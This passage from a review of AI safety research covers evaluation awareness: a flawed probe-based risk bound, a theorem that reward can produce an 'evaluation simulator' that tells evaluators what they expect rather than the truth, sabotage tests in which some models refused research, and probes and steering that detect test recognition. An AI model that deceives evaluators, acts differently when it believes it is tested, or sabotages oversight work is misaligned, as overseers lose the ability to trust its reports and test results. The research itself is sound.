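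The proof of this last result does not hold as printed, because its correction for the probe's mistakes ignores how common the context is. Suppose the context is active on 10% of inputs in both samples, and the system always fails there and never elsewhere. The true risk is 0.10, but with γ = 0.8 the proposed estimate converges to about 0.012 as the tester collects more data. A correct adjustment is possible, since the tester can estimate how common the context is, but it would need its own proof. A tester who can measure losses on deployment inputs doesn't need the probe, because averaging about 740 of those losses gives the same precision. The probe is mainly useful when the tester has deployment inputs but cannot judge the outputs.

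Srivastava's paper is a preprint with no sign of peer review. The passive bound uses a standard, easily checked argument. It assumes that the system behaves exactly like a safe one outside the hidden context and clearly differently inside it. Srivastava cautions that worst-case bounds do not imply that typical trained models have such a context.

### Why rewarding good answers does not guarantee honesty

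Training has a similar problem, since developers can only reward answers they can judge. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a system that answers questions about the weather. The system receives reports of temperature, rainfall and wind speed, which the developers also see. The reports do not mention sunshine, so the developers can only judge answers about sunshine by their best guess.

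Friedl and colleagues call an answer honest if it is the most probable one according to the system's own model of the world. A system might instead learn to be an "evaluation simulator", which gives whatever answer the evaluator would judge correct. Suppose the developers infer sunshine from warm, dry readings and happen to be right throughout the training data. Both kinds of system then earn full reward. Later, smoke covers the sky on a warm, dry day. The developers would guess that the sun was shining, but the system can tell from a pattern in the readings that it wasn't. An honest system reports this, while an evaluation simulator answers that it was sunny.

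The theorem concerns an evaluator who makes no mistakes under the training distributions but would make some under another distribution. If the training strategy does not favour any of the systems that perform optimally in training over the others, it may produce the simulator. Training based only on behavioural feedback therefore cannot guarantee an honest agent, even if the feedback in training is perfect. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the system can learn to predict, every optimal system is a simulator, because matching the mistakes earns more reward than honesty.

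The robust-agent theorems in the previous section take the agent's utility function as given, so they do not solve the problem. An agent can use an accurate model of the weather equally well to predict what the developers will believe or to tell them the truth.

The theorem shows that a simulator *may* result, but not how likely this is. In real training, the architecture and the optimisation method favour some systems over others with the same reward, but nobody knows whether they favour honesty. The theorem also doesn't cover strategies that use evidence from inside the system. If the evaluator would be right under every distribution, the theorem doesn't apply, and rewarding true answers rewards honesty, at least for capable systems with enough information to infer the truth.

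Friedl and colleagues consider only questions about the value of a single variable, and they assume that the developers and the system use the same list of variables. If a system's concepts don't match human ones, it may be unclear what would count as an honest answer to a human question.

### Separating the task from its surroundings

If systems can recognise tests, testers need to know how they do it, because a suspicious request and an unconvincing simulation call for different remedies. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) separated these two causes in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, written for the UK AI Security Institute. They tested whether models acting as research assistants in an AI company would sabotage safety research. Another language model played the user and produced the tools' results.

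For comparison, the researchers took records of their own institute's use of Claude Code, a programming assistant. A language model summarised the task in each record, and the researchers reran these tasks in the simulated environment. This produced three sets of transcripts.

| | Task | Surroundings |
|---|---|---|
| Real use | ordinary programming | real |
| Rerun | the same programming tasks | simulated |
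| Sabotage tests | work on AI models, with chances to sabotage it | simulated |

Real use and the rerun differ mainly in their surroundings, while the rerun and the sabotage tests differ mainly in their tasks. The researchers showed models two transcripts at a time and asked which was more likely to come from a test. When the choice was between real use and the rerun, most models did worse than chance, and the best was right 62% of the time. The models were more reliable at telling the sabotage tests from real use, so they recognised these tests mainly by the task.

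The 62% is the accuracy that these models reached when asked, and a better method might find differences they missed. If no method could exceed 62%, the probability of any particular behaviour could differ by at most 0.24 (2 × 0.62 − 1) between the real and simulated surroundings. All the records of real use came from one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Souly and colleagues point out that a test with a recognisable task is still representative if people bring the same task to the system in deployment, because the system should become suspicious there too. This argument does not apply to the sabotage tests, which are about dangerous situations that rarely or never occur in ordinary use.

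Researchers found no confirmed sabotage of research by the four models they tested (Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and a preview of Claude Opus 4.5), although two of the models often refused to do the research. They add that a model might sabotage research only when it is highly confident that it won't be caught. The result is therefore evidence against frequent sabotage under the tested conditions, but weaker evidence against sabotage by a model that waits for a better opportunity.

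### Reading internal states and altering them

Researchers can also examine a model's internals to find out whether it distinguishes tests from real use. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compared models' answers with the information in their internal states, using 37 open-weight models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The models were first asked to classify transcripts as tests or real use. They were scored by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen test is rated more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen transcript of real use, so guessing gives 0.5. The best model scored 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people in an earlier study, and 24 of the 37 did better than chance.

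Some of this came from recognising the format, since tests tend to use multiple-choice questions or formal wording. A second dataset of 5,733 prompts paired both benchmark and casual formats with each context, and the best score fell to 0.622. The score for the model Gemma 2 9B fell from 0.676 to 0.508, so it had relied mostly on format.

To read internal states, researchers train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the context from the activity of the network's units. The probes kept an AUROC above 0.98 even on rewritten prompts that pushed the models' own answers below chance, so the information was still inside the models when their answers no longer reflected it. However, the activity that a probe uses might have no effect on the model's behaviour. A probe can also detect the format instead of the context, and the paper cites earlier work showing that probes trained in the usual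 way mostly do this.

Researchers can also alter the internal states through activation steering, a shift intervention that adds a fixed pattern to the network's activity while it runs. Adding the pattern associated with tests changed the models' behaviour on three other tasks, while adding random patterns did not. This is better evidence that the pattern plays a causal role, though this part of the study concentrated on two small models. The result also doesn't show that the pattern represents "being tested", because adding it might change several things at once.

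Across the experiments, measures of evaluation awareness were largely unrelated, and only one of 15 correlations was significant. Models that were better at recognising tests were less resistant to changes in how a request was framed (ρ = −0.79). A low score on one measure is therefore weak evidence that a model will behave the same way after release as it did in testing.

Several causal explanations can fit the same network, as Méloux and colleagues argued in 2025. For example, a network might have two separate units, A and B, that each detect signs of a test, and it might refuse a request if either unit is active. A researcher who switches off everything except A finds that the refusals continue and concludes that A explains them. Another researcher finds the same for B. A third switches off one unit at a time and sees no change. Each result is correct, but the explanations make different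 predictions. If the signs that A detects are missing in deployment, the first researcher will expect the refusals to stop, but B may keep them going.

Unlike the barometer's keeper, researchers can set any unit in a network to any value. Switching off A and B together would settle this example. In a large network, researchers cannot try every combination, and they still have to interpret what a unit detects, which might be a test or merely a formal style. The ambiguity is harmless if all the remaining explanations predict the same behaviour in the conditions that matter. An auditor can check this by looking for conditions where their predictions differ and testing the system there.

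Developers can also try to train a model to ignore the context. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel*, penalised models during training when a probe could use their internal states to tell the contexts apart. This reduced context-dependent failures in several artificial cases without a measurable loss of usefulness. In one case, where the model agreed with users' mistaken scientific views, the failures disappeared at about the point when the probe could no longer identify the context. In another, where models wrote insecure code under certain conditions, the failures became rarer even though the probe could still identify the context. Stronger penalties did not always work better, and some failures disappeared and then returned. Even if a probe finds nothing, the information may be elsewhere in the network or in a form that this type of probe cannot detect.

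### When a system misjudges where it is

An AI system can respond differently to tests and real tasks only as far as it can tell them apart, and it can mistake either for the other. Suppose a suspiciously convenient file of passwords turns up in 50% of tests and 1% of real tasks. If 1% of all the system's tasks are tests, finding such a file raises the probability of a test to 34%. If half are tests, it raises the probability to 98%. A system that spent most of its training in simulations might behave as if the 98% figure were right, even after release. It could then mistake a real company's computers for part of a test and do damage that it would have avoided if it had recognised them as real.

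Evidence that a model has inferred it is being tested usually comes from what it writes. In sabotage tests by Souly and colleagues, the preview of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 12.7% of cases when it answered directly and in 17.1% when it reasoned first. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 26.5% and 36.3%. These models date from 2025, and the rates may be quite different for newer ones. A model can also act on a suspicion without mentioning it, or mention one that doesn't affect its actions.

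The testing procedure also complicates the count. The language model running the test could return to an earlier point in the conversation and try again, and it often did so when the tested model refused or mentioned a test. Counting only the final versions therefore favours conversations in which the tested model happened not to voice a suspicion, so the researchers also counted mentions in any version and averaged over all versions.

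To find out whether a suspicion changes a model's behaviour, researchers have to vary the suspicion while keeping the request the same. Nayan and colleagues gave 35 models the same harmful requests with different introductions and had another language model judge the responses.

| Introduction | Share of harmful requests the models complied with |
|---|---|
| None | 18.0% |
| "This is a real situation" | 12.2% |
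| A grader will assess the response | 13.2% |

Models complied less often with either introduction than without one, but compliance differed by only one percentage point between the two introductions. The average may hide larger effects in individual models, some in opposite directions. Of 140 comparisons between an introduction and the plain request, 21 were significant when the language model judged the responses, but only one was significant when the researchers searched them for keywords.

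In a separate experiment on one model with 2,587 pairs of prompts, outright refusals fell from 16.5% to 10.7% when the request was hypothetical instead of real. A rise in ambiguous answers offset most of that drop, and the rate of clear compliance barely changed. Introductions that present a request as hypothetical or mention a grader can change more than what the model infers about its surroundings, so they are not clean interventions on that inference. Mentioning a grader, for example, also hints that the model should be careful, and the model might follow that hint without concluding anything about whether the situation is real.
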